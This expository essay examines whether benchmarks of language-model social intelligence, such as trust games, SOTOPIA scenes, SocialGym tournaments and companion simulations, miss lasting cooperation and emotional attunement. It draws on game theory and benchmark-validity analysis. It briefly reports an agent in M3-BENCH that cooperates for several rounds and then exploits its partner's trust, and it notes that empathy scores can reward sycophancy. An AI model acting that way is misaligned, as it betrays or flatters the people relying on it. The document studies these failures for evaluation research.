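# Whether benchmarks of language-model social intelligence miss long-term cooperation and emotional alignment

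## What the tests measure and what critics say they leave out

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies tune these models for conversation and offer them as assistants, which people use for coding and search but also for advice, companionship and comfort. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how well these systems deal with people and to compare one model with another. They usually call the quality they want to measure social intelligence, the ability to understand other people or agents and to act well in relation to them.

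Most of these benchmarks are short tests in which a model answers a question, plays a scene, or makes a few moves in a game. Critics, many of whom build such benchmarks themselves, argue that this leaves out what matters in a lasting relationship, which is whether cooperation lasts when problems arise and whether an assistant keeps responding well to a person's feelings as they change.

Researchers define social intelligence differently. *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the ability to understand and manage social relationships, and separates social awareness (tracking what others feel and believe) from social facility (interacting with them smoothly and effectively). *SocialEval* (Wang, Dai and colleagues) ties it to reaching social goals. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay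 and Loftin, 2025) defines it as the ability to build and maintain long-term relationships with others whose behaviour is not always predictable. By that last definition, a test that ends after one conversation hardly measures social intelligence, so part of the dispute is about what the term means.

### Questions, scenes and games

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), which presents a suite of 22 games for language models, sorts existing tests into fixed questions, open-ended conversations and games.

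Many of the fixed questions test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe, want or feel. *ToMBench* (2024), one such benchmark, links this ability to empathetic communication and to maintaining relationships. In the classic item, the false-belief task, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, her flatmate moves them to a shelf, and the question is where Anna will look first. The right answer is the drawer, because Anna does not know the keys were moved. Other fixed tests are about conduct. Xu and colleagues wrote 500 four-option questions from requests for help posted on Reddit, and took the consensus of the five most endorsed replies as the correct answer.

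Role-played conversations have no answer key. SOTOPIA, the best-known environment of this type, gives two characters a shared scenario and a private goal each. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) describes scenes in which one character, who is passionate about social work, must persuade the other to donate to a charity. At each turn, a model playing one of the characters can speak, gesture, act physically or leave. Afterwards, a person or, more often, a model judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) rates the performance, for instance from 0 to 10 on how far the character reached its goal.

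Testing an assistant requires someone to play the user, and a user simulator is a second language model that takes this role. In an example from *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a simulated woman opens by admitting that she is getting married next year and is terrified. If the assistant remarks that she seems to see marriage as giving up her own say, she goes on to talk about losing control of her life. If it sweetly tells her that such nerves are normal and that the couple will be very happy, she answers "mm" and stops confiding in it. How closely simulators resemble real users is a separate question. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work outside emotional companionship in which the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0 on an index where humans scored 92.7, and in which changing the simulator moved the same assistant's score by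 17.2 percentage points.

Structured games have fixed rules and roles, and the rules decide the outcome. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a trust game in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If both defect, neither gets any. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player loses 1. The game is repeated between the same two players, who remember the earlier rounds. After each round, the match continues with probability δ, so its expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds. In the paper's sample matches, δ is 0.8, which gives an expected length of five rounds. A model's score is its average number of points per round.

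### Long-term cooperation and emotional alignment

Long-term cooperation lasts over many rounds or sessions (a session is one continuous conversation) and recovers after mistakes and betrayals. The sample matches from the trust game illustrate why recovery belongs in the definition. Two models, Gemini-3-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2, played ten matches. In five, both cooperated in every round. In the other five, one side defected in the opening round and the pair never reached mutual cooperation, although one of these matches lasted twelve rounds. Ten matches between two models prove little, but an average of points per round combines these two very different patterns into one middling number.

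Emotional alignment, or attunement, is how well an assistant's responses fit a person's feelings and longer-term needs as these change. Warmth is not enough for it. Someone who goes over the same grievance every evening may feel better after each sympathetic reply and worse after a month of them. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) has a neighbouring notion, "expressive alignment": the fit between a system's communicative performance and a person's emotional, cognitive and relational needs, on condition that the system stays truthful, keeps its role clear and does not manipulate. The system need not feel anything, much as an audience can find a performance moving without asking whether the actor truly grieves. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) brings in time. On its account, nobody can tell whether a companion system is properly aligned without looking at how it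 interacts with its users' psychology and behaviour over time, since person and system influence each other. (Some philosophers use "emotional alignment" for a different idea: Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, mean that an AI should evoke feelings in users that fit its capacities and moral status.)

### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the critics' case is this:

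1. The tests in common use are short and structured.
2. Lasting cooperation and emotional alignment appear only over time.
3. Scores on short tests do not predict them.
4. People use assistants in ways where they matter.

The tests are short. The trust game averages about five rounds at the setting above, SOTOPIA episodes are independent of one another, and a CompanionBench conversation stops after 20 turns. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds, not just social ones, and found that fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Some longer tests do exist. Goel and Zhu chain 40 episodes between the same two characters, who remember the earlier ones, so a character who has already given to charity may be reluctant to give again. The premise is therefore true at most of usual practice, and it would be refuted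 if developers routinely ran and reported tests spanning many sessions.

**The qualities appear only over time.** In one sense this is true by definition, since a ten-minute test cannot show whether someone keeps a promise for a year. The more debatable claim is that long interactions reveal behavior that was not visible early on. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, describe an agent that cooperates for several rounds and then exploits the other side's trust at a critical moment. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, worry about "emotional amnesia", where two simulated characters quarrel and one of them behaves at their next meeting as though nothing had happened. Çelikok and colleagues point to users who have had to correct an assistant's mistakes repeatedly, a situation for which training on short interactions may not prepare it. These examples describe what can go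 wrong, but support for the premise would be measurements showing that models behave differently late in an interaction than they did early. If behavior in the first few rounds predicted behavior in the hundredth, that would be evidence against the premise, and the length of a test would hardly matter.

**Short-test scores do not predict them.** The argument depends mostly on this premise, because a test can leave out a great deal and still rank models correctly if the part it samples rises and falls with the rest. Bean and colleagues define content validity as whether a test's tasks represent all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure, and predictive validity as how well its score forecasts the real outcome it stands for. The first two premises, if accepted, show only a failure of content validity. Both kinds belong to construct validity, which is whether a test measures what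 it claims to. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence on this.

The argument that benchmark scores fail to predict behavior often starts from *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes literal theory of mind, predicting what a partner will do, from functional theory of mind, adapting to that partner. The test is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always makes the same move. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Regret is the number of points the best possible play would have earned minus the number the model earned. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best play is paper every time, and random play has a regret of 1 per round on average. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly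 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.971 per round, so it played almost as if at random. Its regret would have been 0.048 per round if it had acted on its own predictions.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists this "knowing-doing gap" among the main criticisms of theory-of-mind tests. But the gap only partly supports the claim that benchmarks miss long-term cooperation and emotional alignment. The experiment used models that are now several generations old, and it compared their prediction scores with their results in a simple game, not in a relationship with a person. He and colleagues also found that models with high theory-of-mind scores tended to win hidden-role games, so the two kinds of skill sometimes go together. A direct test would put many models through a short benchmark, measure the same models over weeks of interaction with people, and compare the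 rankings. Little or no correlation would support the critics. If the correlation were strong, critics could still object that the short test covers too little, but developers could keep using it to choose between models.

**People use assistants in ways where this matters.** The relevant evidence is how many people return to the same assistant for company or advice, and how they fare. Liu and colleagues write that AI companionship is now used at scale, and cite a finding that heavier use goes with more loneliness and emotional dependence. The correlation doesn't show which comes first, since lonely people may simply use companions more. They also mention that Character.AI, a companion-chat company, closed open-ended chat to under-18s in late 2025, and that five lawsuits over harm to young people reached settlement in principle in January 2026. The premise would be wrong if people overwhelmingly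 used assistants for one-off tasks. A low percentage of companionship use wouldn't be enough to disprove it, because a small share of a very large public is still a lot of people.

### What benchmark authors concede

Most of the people who make this argument build such tests themselves. In their limitations section, He and colleagues, whose games all end in a clear result, write that many real interactions, such as resolving a disagreement or building long-term trust, have no clear criterion for winning or losing and cannot be reduced to one score. They leave open whether the skills their games measure carry over to dealings with humans. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), which tests emotional companionship, likewise acknowledges that its metrics capture the observable quality of a dialogue and the experience of the relationship but do not address dependence or privacy in long-term use.

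Fu and colleagues complain that most benchmarks "only test short, one-off scenarios", so nobody can tell whether social competence lasts. Their own simulation covers twelve hours of simulated time. Liu and colleagues also object that a single score for empathy mixes up tone and substance. Such a score rewards sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests), which a good companion has to resist.

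The concession by He and colleagues deserves more trust than Fu's and Liu's complaints. A paper that introduces a new benchmark or design has to find fault with the old ones, and both complaints come from passages that do so. He and colleagues make their concession in a limitations section, where it goes against their own interest. But they concede only that they have not measured long-term trust, not that measuring it would change their rankings.

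### The case for short games

The first good reason to use short tests is reproducibility, since a game with fixed rules gives every laboratory the same task and scoring. Xie and colleagues list three advantages of the classic games: economists and psychologists have established what good play looks like, the payoffs make it easier to isolate one social skill at a time, and results can be compared with decades of experiments on people. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) makes much the same case for games that are tightly controlled and well understood in theory, but acknowledges that it covers only the simplest of them, with two players and two choices each.

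Games are also cheap to score and need no judge. The rules decided each of the 4,588 matches that He and colleagues ran. Model judges cost money and are known to favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. Counting points avoids these biases but may not show why an agent cooperates. Xie and colleagues point out that a high rate of cooperation may come from goodwill or from an agent waiting for a chance to take advantage. Yue and colleagues add that the fixed formats that make their benchmark reproducible may favour models that adapt well to the format over models that would do better in looser settings.

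Longer tests have their own problems. Yue and colleagues warn that companies change the models behind a product name without changing the name, so a study that runs for months may not be following the same system throughout. The model used as a judge can also become less accurate as the conversation grows. When Goel and Zhu chained episodes together, they read the transcripts and found that GPT-4 overrated how believable the characters were, mostly late in the chain. They then gave GPT-4 a checklist of eight faults, such as repeating sentences or drifting into the other character's personality, and deducted 5 points from a 10-point scale for each. Any two faults reduce a conversation's score to zero, so a model's score late in a long chain depends heavily on how the testers corrected the judge.

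## What theory says about short games and long relationships

The trust game that Yue and colleagues use is a prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard model of two parties who would both gain by cooperating but can each do better by letting the other down. In the standard notation, a player's payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 2 (reward) | S = −1 (sucker's payoff) |
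| Player defects | T = 3 (temptation) | P = 0 (punishment) |

Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the partner does, because it earns 3 points instead of 2 if the partner cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 0 points each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

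Adding rounds does not make cooperation rational if both players know which round is the last. In the tenth of ten rounds there is no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, so cooperating there gains them nothing later, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains that it works even if the players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds. It describes people's behavior poorly, since they tend to cooperate until the last few rounds of long games of fixed length. One reason may be that the argument requires each player to be certain that the other will choose rationally on the next move, even after a long run of cooperation that a rational player should never have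 begun.

### A long future in a short game

An uncertain ending, such as the trust game's continuation probability δ creates, removes the last round from which this reasoning starts. Suppose that the partner plays Grim Trigger, a rule that cooperates until the other side defects once and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates earns R in each of an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects now earns T once and then P in every later round, for an expected total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

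R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Waiting to defect does not change the comparison, because the expected number of remaining rounds is the same throughout the match.

With the trust game's payoffs, the threshold δ is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3, or an expected length of 1.5 rounds. Cooperating throughout then earns an average of 2 × 1.5 = 3 points, the same as a single defection. At the δ of 0.8 in the sample matches, cooperation earns an average of 10 points, while defection still earns 3. The prospect of losing the other side's cooperation, which holds a long partnership together, can therefore be present in a very short game, so anything short games miss about lasting relationships is not simply due to their length.

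*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested whether the prospect of future rounds affects cooperation separately from the length of a game. In an experiment with 390 students, some played games in which a die roll after each round decided whether the game continued. Others played a fixed number of rounds, equal to the average length of the random games. In games averaging two rounds, 30.9% of first-round choices were cooperative when the ending was random and 13.3% when it was fixed. In games averaging four rounds, the figures were 46.2% and 34.6%. Other comparisons are less clear. The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) mentions an experiment on contributions to a public good in which a random ending produced no more cooperation than a fixed one.

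The threshold only shows when cooperation can last. It does not depend on S, the payoff for cooperating with a partner who defects, because the derivation assumes that the partner starts by cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette also consider a stricter condition, that cooperating should be at least as good as defecting even if the partner is equally likely to play Grim Trigger or to defect every time. For the trust game, this raises the threshold to δ = 1/2, or two rounds on average. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is at least as good as defecting for anyone who thinks there is at least a one-in-eight chance that the partner plays Grim Trigger.

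People take time to act on these incentives. The survey pools data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants and estimates cooperation in a game whose payoffs differ from the trust game's only in scale. In their first match, about 49% of people would cooperate in the opening round at δ = 0.105, and 62% at δ = 0.895. By their fifteenth match, the estimates are 20% and 81%. Matches in the trust-game benchmark are independent, so a model can't learn from earlier ones.

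In the benchmark's tournament, each of six models from 2025 played all the others. Yue and colleagues added two fixed rules for comparison, Grim Trigger and Tit-for-Tat. Tit-for-Tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. Unbroken mutual cooperation would score 2 points per round. Qwen3-max came first with 1.867, followed by GPT-5-mini with 1.836. No other model beat both Grim Trigger (1.811) and Tit-for-Tat (1.782), and DeepSeek-v3.2 came last with 1.648.

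They also varied δ from 0.70 to 0.95, which gives expected lengths from 3.3 to 20 rounds. All these values are well above both thresholds, so cooperation could last at any of them. Yet most models scored best at about 13 rounds, longer matches helped some and hurt others, and the ranking changed noticeably. This supports the critics more than the tournament scores do, because it suggests that a ranking from short matches may not hold in longer ones, even with the same payoffs. But each pair in the sample matches met only ten times, so chance may explain part of the change in ranking. Experiments designed to make cooperation last longer test the point more directly.

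### What the payoff table leaves out

The payoff table defines cooperation in advance. Both players know the two possible moves, see every past move and agree on what it was. Working relationships, by contrast, depend on agreements that leave most things unstated. Çelikok and colleagues imagine a team lead, Alice, who spends weeks teaching an AI assistant to be considerate towards her colleagues. The assistant stays terse under pressure and assigns work unfairly to people who have mentioned personal constraints. Those people stop mentioning their constraints, the assistant never asks, and Alice gives up on it. A scorer could not mark any single move in this story as a defection. The assistant fails because it doesn't grasp how much Alice's request covered or notice that people have stopped mentioning their constraints.

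The trust game also leaves out mistakes, since every move comes out as the player intended. If each move has a small chance of going wrong, a single slip sets off a long chain of retaliation between two Tit-for-Tat players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their average payoff in a long game as (R + P + S + T)/4. With the trust game's payoffs, that is 1 point per round, half of what they would earn without errors and no better than if they chose their moves by tossing coins. Grim Trigger copes even less well with mistakes, because one slip ends its cooperation for good. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) calculated how simple strategies fare against each other when errors occur and players take turns. Grim formed one of the uncooperative equilibria, while a rule they call Forgiver dominated the cooperative one. Grim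 Trigger's narrow lead over Tit-for-Tat in the error-free tournament is therefore a poor guide to what works when people make mistakes.

Game theory can represent some kinds of repair, such as forgiving some defections at random. By the encyclopedia's formula, a player in the trust game can forgive two defections in three without inviting exploitation. A short test would seldom call for forgiveness, though. If each move had a 1% chance of error, only about one five-round match in ten would contain an error. Testers could plant errors, which would require fewer resources than running longer matches. But a game with only two possible moves doesn't let players offer apologies or explanations, both of which matter in theories of how people disclose feelings and repair relationships.

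The payoff table also stays the same in every round, while people's needs change. A widower who wants company every evening in the first month may need encouragement to see his friends by the sixth month, and the reply that helped him before may now keep him at home. Game theorists study games whose payoffs change, but a tester who builds one has to decide beforehand how the person's needs will develop, and finding that out is a large part of a companion's job.

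Detecting slow changes in behavior requires a longer study, even if the payoffs stay the same. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 consecutive weekdays. For about a week, players defected earlier and earlier in each game, as backward induction would suggest, but then cooperation stopped declining. About 40% of the players kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, although this cost them money. On the first day, these players had cooperated about as often as the rest and earned about as much, so researchers could not have distinguished the two groups from a single session. Earlier researchers, extrapolating from shorter experiments, had expected cooperation to disappear completely.

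This result supports the premise that some qualities appear only over time, at least for people. Its implications for assistants are less clear. The players changed partners after every game, so they were learning about a population rather than building a relationship. Also, a language model that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones cannot learn from day to day as the players did, although its user can.

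### Training for long relationships

Çelikok and colleagues extend the argument from testing to training. One difficulty they see is that training interactions are short. Another is that people change their behaviour when an assistant acts a little differently from a human colleague, as Alice's team did by going quiet. Records of people working together may contain no such reactions, so a model that imitates those records may never learn how to respond.

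They propose that the assistant imitate people only at the start, and then rely on two assumptions about them. The first is that people are consistent, meaning that over a whole interaction a person scores almost as well as they would have by repeating the best single action against their partner's actual moves. The second is that people in the same population are compatible, meaning that any two of them do about as well as in some efficient equilibrium of the one-round game. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone, and it is efficient here if no other equilibrium is better for both. The assistant aims to keep the human partner's payoff close to what they would get in such an efficient equilibrium.

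In the derived strategy, called imitate-then-commit, the assistant copies how people in the population behave for just long enough to learn its partner's preferences. It then commits to a fixed way of playing, chosen so that a partner who adapts to it does almost as well as before. Keeping the imitation short saves a great deal of data, because the bound on the number of recorded interactions grows roughly with N^(2(m + 1)), where N is the number of available actions and m is the number of rounds to imitate. With two actions, each extra round multiplies the requirement by about four, so imitating five rounds is feasible but imitating a hundred is not.

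However, the theory fails on the prisoner's dilemma. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) acknowledge this in a longer paper, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, where they point out that mutual defection is the only outcome of that game in which neither player has any regret. The consistency condition compares a player's score with what constant defection would have earned against the same moves. Against a partner who cooperated throughout, that is 3 points per round, so a player who also cooperated and earned 2 fails the condition. In reality the partner would have stopped cooperating after the first defection, and the calculation with δ depends on that response. Compatibility does not solve the problem, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-round game and therefore counts as efficient. The theory fits coordination,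 where people share an interest in settling on a convention, such as how blunt to be when reviewing a colleague's work, but it does not explain why people cooperate when they could gain by defecting.

The model's other simplifications also matter for relationships. Preferences and the length of the interaction are both fixed. Loftin and colleagues prove that the two assumptions are not enough for cooperation with a stranger, since a population's conventions can be arbitrary and the assistant has to see them in use. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023), which sets out an earlier version of the model, leaves open how well cooperation survives noise. The bound on data is of little use for conversation, where the actions are possible replies. With only a thousand possible replies, each extra round of imitation multiplies the data required by a million. Once the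 assistant has committed, it stops adapting and tries to "coerce" the partner, in the paper's word, into a strategy that serves the partner well. That may be acceptable for dividing up work, but a companion that studied someone for a week and then never changed its manner would by definition lack emotional alignment.

Çelikok and colleagues report no experiments, and Alice is hypothetical, so they have not shown that short training causes failures like hers. Part of her trouble may be forgetting. In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) gave assistants a memory by having the model write notes on the user's preferences after each session and giving it those notes at the start of the next. They tested this with 100 simulated users, each with three preferences, who worked through 20 sessions on each of five sets of problems. In general, memory led to more correct solutions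 in fewer turns, and users had to repeat their preferences less often. The gains were steepest in the early sessions. One small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did slightly worse with memory until the researchers trained it with rewards for notes that covered every preference the user had insisted on. Results from a study with 19 people over three sessions also favoured memory.

The reward in that training came from what users did during a session and required no game theory. But the simulated users state a preference whenever the assistant violates it, and their preferences never change. A memory like this might have fixed the terse updates, which Alice kept correcting, but it would have done little for her colleagues, who had stopped saying what they needed. To find out whether the game-theoretic objective adds anything, researchers would have to compare an assistant trained on it with one that has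 a good memory, using people who stop giving feedback when an assistant fails them.

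## Short games and role-played scenes

Mehri and colleagues' simulation of 20 sessions is unusual, because most published rankings of models' social skill are based on single games or scenes. Much of this work goes back to SOTOPIA, which Xuhui Zhou, Hao Zhu and colleagues released in 2023. Earlier benchmarks such as SocialIQA (2019) asked multiple-choice questions about social situations, whereas SOTOPIA had models act out a scene in which each had to respond to the other. According to *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), SOTOPIA has 450 scenarios.

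In SOTOPIA, as He and colleagues describe it, the judge rates each character on seven scales, one of which covers relationships. Believability, knowledge and reaching the goal run from 0 to 10, relationship and financial benefit from −5 to 5, and keeping secrets and respecting social rules from −10 to 0, where 0 is best. But the judge has to guess the effect on the relationship from one scene, after which the two characters do not interact again (except in the chained version, LIFELONG-SOTOPIA).

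### SocialGym's tournament

SocialGym runs on an extended version of SOTOPIA's software, and two of its three authors, Zhou and Maarten Sap, worked on both. The main change is that the rules of a game decide the score. The 22 games fall into five families:

- Six normal-form games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and rock, paper, scissors, in which players choose their moves at the same time, mostly without talking.
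- Four economic games about dividing or sharing resources.
- Four bluffing games, such as Liar's Dice.
- Six hidden-role games. In Werewolves, for example, two of the six players are secretly werewolves who kill the others by night, and each day everyone discusses whom to vote out.
- Two social strategy games, Survivor and Dead Last, in which players form alliances and vote each other out.

The prisoner's dilemma lasts five rounds, and no game with a fixed number of rounds has more than 12. Most of the others run until enough players are eliminated.

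Ten models took part: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and seven open models from the Gemma and Qwen families with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). Each played at least 54 matches of every game, never against itself. To rate them, He and colleagues split each match into pairs of players from different models. The player with the higher score wins the comparison, and a tie counts as half a win for each. They then fit Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference between two ratings into a probability of winning:

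P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The ratings are the ten values that together make the recorded results most probable, subject to a penalty on extreme values and an average of 1000. GPT-5-mini came first with 1122 and Qwen3-1.7B last with 922. By the formula, this 200-point gap means GPT-5-mini should win about 76% of their comparisons.

### Winning is not the same as cooperating

Converting scores into wins is a poor way to rate players in games about cooperation. With the trust game's payoffs, two models that cooperate for all five rounds earn 10 points each, and two that always defect earn nothing, but an Elo rating counts both matches as ties. A player can guarantee at least a tie by always defecting but can never win by always cooperating. Yue and colleagues avoid this flaw by using average points per round, which are higher when a pair does well together.

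He and colleagues exclude four other cooperation and coordination games from the Elo ratings. For these they report how often a model outscored the others in the same match, which they acknowledge does not measure how often the group succeeded. In one of the four, the public goods game, players normally share a common pot equally and keep whatever they did not put in, so whoever gives least scores highest. Gemma3-4B never outscored anyone in that game, but a model that gave generously every time would have had the same result.

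In the bargaining game, which does count towards the ratings, two players take turns proposing how to split 10 tokens, and if one refuses the other's offer, neither gets any. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half, and won 56% of its games. GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76%. Accepting four tokens leaves a player better off than getting none, and it may be a sensible concession between long-standing partners, but in this tournament it brings the player closer to a loss.

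SocialGym comes closest to measuring trust with two games, Survivor and Dead Last, in which players declare alliances aloud. After naming an ally, GPT-5-mini spared that player in its next vote 98% of the time, whereas a random vote would spare the ally 73% of the time. The measure covers only that next vote, and both games end once three players remain.

The games with free discussion do test how models deal with each other. He and colleagues replayed four of them without the discussion. In Werewolves, GPT-5-mini's villagers then won 30% of their games, down from 96%, and the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated models shrank from 725 to 232 points. The drop might have come only from losing the chance to think before voting, so the researchers also gave the models a private turn for reasoning. GPT-5-mini's villagers still won just 22% of their games, which shows that their success depended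 on what the players told one another.

### How rankings shift between families

He and colleagues also rated the models on each family of games separately. The table compares each family's ranking with the overall one by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Family | Games counted in ratings | Correlation with overall ranking | Split-half reliability |
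|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | 6 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Social strategy | 2 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Normal-form | 4 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Bluffing | 4 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Economic | 2 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

Split-half reliability measures how much chance affects a ranking. The researchers randomly divided a family's matches into two halves, ranked the models on each half, correlated the two rankings, and corrected for the smaller amount of data in each half. Even if a family's true ranking matched the overall one, noise would lower the correlation between the measured rankings to about the square root of the reliability. The economic games have a reliability of 0.68, so that correlation would be about 0.82. The observed correlation is only 0.04, and chance alone explains the gap poorly.

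Some of the shifts mean less than they seem to, though. The two economic games reliably separate GPT-5-mini from the other nine models, but they don't reliably separate those nine, which are all within 64 points of each other. A rank correlation still gives the order of the nine the same weight as a well-established one. In the normal-form games, the median model rated only 10 points above a player that chose moves at random, compared with 205 points in the hidden-role games. Nobody can do much better than random play in rock, paper, scissors against a random opponent, so there is little skill to measure. The hidden-role games' high correlation with the overall ranking is also partly circular, because they supply 43% of the rated matches. However, weighting all five families equally produced a ranking that correlated with the overall one at 0.96.

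The bluffing games are the best evidence that the type of game matters. Their reliability is high, yet Gemma3-4B came third and the much larger Gemma3-27B came last. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, came first in Sheriff of Nottingham, a game where merchants try to bribe an inspector. It came first largely because it smuggled little and, as inspector, searched most of the bags that came with a bribe.

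A reliability of 0.9 means that the same ten models would probably finish in a similar order if they played the same games again. It gives no information about other models or longer interactions. GPT-5-mini was the strongest model in the group, and the leading systems of late 2026 are far more capable.

### What the correlations with other tests mean

Ratings from hidden-role games had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ToMBench and 0.87 with FANToM, whose questions are about what the people in a conversation know and believe. For economic games, the correlation was close to zero with ToMBench and 0.41 with FANToM. This could mean that theory-of-mind questions capture how well models detect liars but not how well they share resources.

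Ten models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.90 among ten models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 0.98, and a correlation of zero has an interval of about −0.6 to 0.6. These intervals assume the models are independent, but all ten come from three companies, so the uncertainty may be greater.

Model size may also explain much of the 0.90 correlation. Hidden-role ratings correlated at 0.81 with MMLU-Pro, a general exam of knowledge and reasoning. In the scores that He and colleagues publish, ToMBench and MMLU-Pro also rank the ten models similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. The models range from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini, and the stronger ones tend to do better at most things, so the 0.90 correlation does not show that models win these games through theory of mind. It is also not evidence about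 longer interactions, because both measures come from short tests.

A model's conduct during short games can provide evidence of its trustworthiness that a count of wins misses. Overall ratings had a correlation of only 0.28 with scores on PrivacyLens, a test of whether a model recognises that sharing something would be inappropriate. But PrivacyLens scores had a correlation of 0.76 with how well models kept secrets in Chameleon, and 0.65 in Spyfall. GPT-4o, which ranked second overall, never gave away the secret word in its Chameleon clues, but it named the word in the discussion that followed in 96% of games.

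There is also a little evidence about length. The standard deviation of the ratings rose from 26 points in one-round games to 53 in games with a fixed number of rounds and 89 in open-ended ones, which fits the critics' view that longer interactions bring out differences between models. However, the open-ended games are mostly about bluffing and hidden roles, so they differ from the others in more than length.

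Models carry nothing from one tournament match to the next. In a separate experiment with three hidden-role games, a model wrote a short lesson after each loss and took its last three lessons into the next match. The average changes, 19 points for GPT-5-mini and 9 for Qwen3-32B, were too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-5-mini gained 51 points from a longer playbook it wrote after ten games against itself, mostly because it got better at Werewolves. These notes were about the game rather than the partner, and the prompt for the short lessons told the model that its next match would have different players.

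### Single replies in Social Arena

He and colleagues spent about $170 on access to commercial models for their tournament. Social Arena relies on human judgement instead, and Wang and colleagues spent $132,400 recruiting and training annotators. They had people judge a single reply, partly to limit that cost.

Each of the 5,702 scenarios gives a model a short plot, a scene and a few lines of dialogue to continue. In one, Alex, whose company has just raised money, meets his former colleague Jamie, whose department is losing staff. Jamie mentions working weekends for three weeks and answering emails at 2 a.m., and the model has to write Alex's reply. In each scenario, the model first writes inferences about what the characters feel, want and know, and then replies in one to three sentences. A Qwen model wrote the scenarios from random combinations of features such as the type of relationship,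 whether the characters' interests conflict, and how formal the occasion is.

Fifteen models competed, and every pair met in 50 to 80 scenarios. At least three annotators compared the two answers and chose one, or marked both as good or both as poor. The majority decided, and the results, based on 17,676 votes, went into Elo ratings. All three annotators agreed in 39% of cases and all three disagreed in 8%. Random choices among the four labels would have given 6% and 38%, so the votes contain a real signal along with plenty of disagreement. GPT-5.1 came first, closely followed by Qwen3-max and Doubao-seed-1.8. (The researchers include employees of Alibaba, which makes Qwen.)

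As in SocialGym, the models' ranking depended on the setting. Friendship, family, romance and conflict each produced a ranking that held up when the researchers split the data in half, but these rankings correlated only weakly with one another. Developers might therefore reasonably choose different models for a companion and a negotiator.

Annotators also had to explain their choices. A language model split these explanations into 51,203 judgements on specific points, which the researchers grouped into 100 dimensions. Several of the most frequent dimensions concerned whether a reply helped to form, maintain or repair a relationship. Negative judgements outnumbered positive ones on nearly all the frequent dimensions. Wang and colleagues conclude that people judge social intelligence by what happens to a relationship over time, so benchmarks need rethinking.

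But no annotator saw what happened to any relationship. Jamie never answers, so someone who praised Alex's reply for protecting the friendship was predicting Jamie's reaction. Such predictions may well be good, since people make them all the time, but the critiques are evidence of what annotators care about, not of which models keep friendships going. Wang and colleagues' account of the format is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion. They write that single replies were sufficient for most evaluation needs in early trials, and they plan to add longer dialogues later.

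The instructions may also have encouraged the concern with relationships. Under the guidelines, annotators had to put long-term interests first, so a concession that ended a quarrel but made the character look weak did not count as good. Filters kept real-life scenes only if they involved something like emotional needs, clashing values or maintaining a relationship. The same filters removed serious betrayals and scenes of long-term planning, so the test leaves out some of the hardest problems in relationships.

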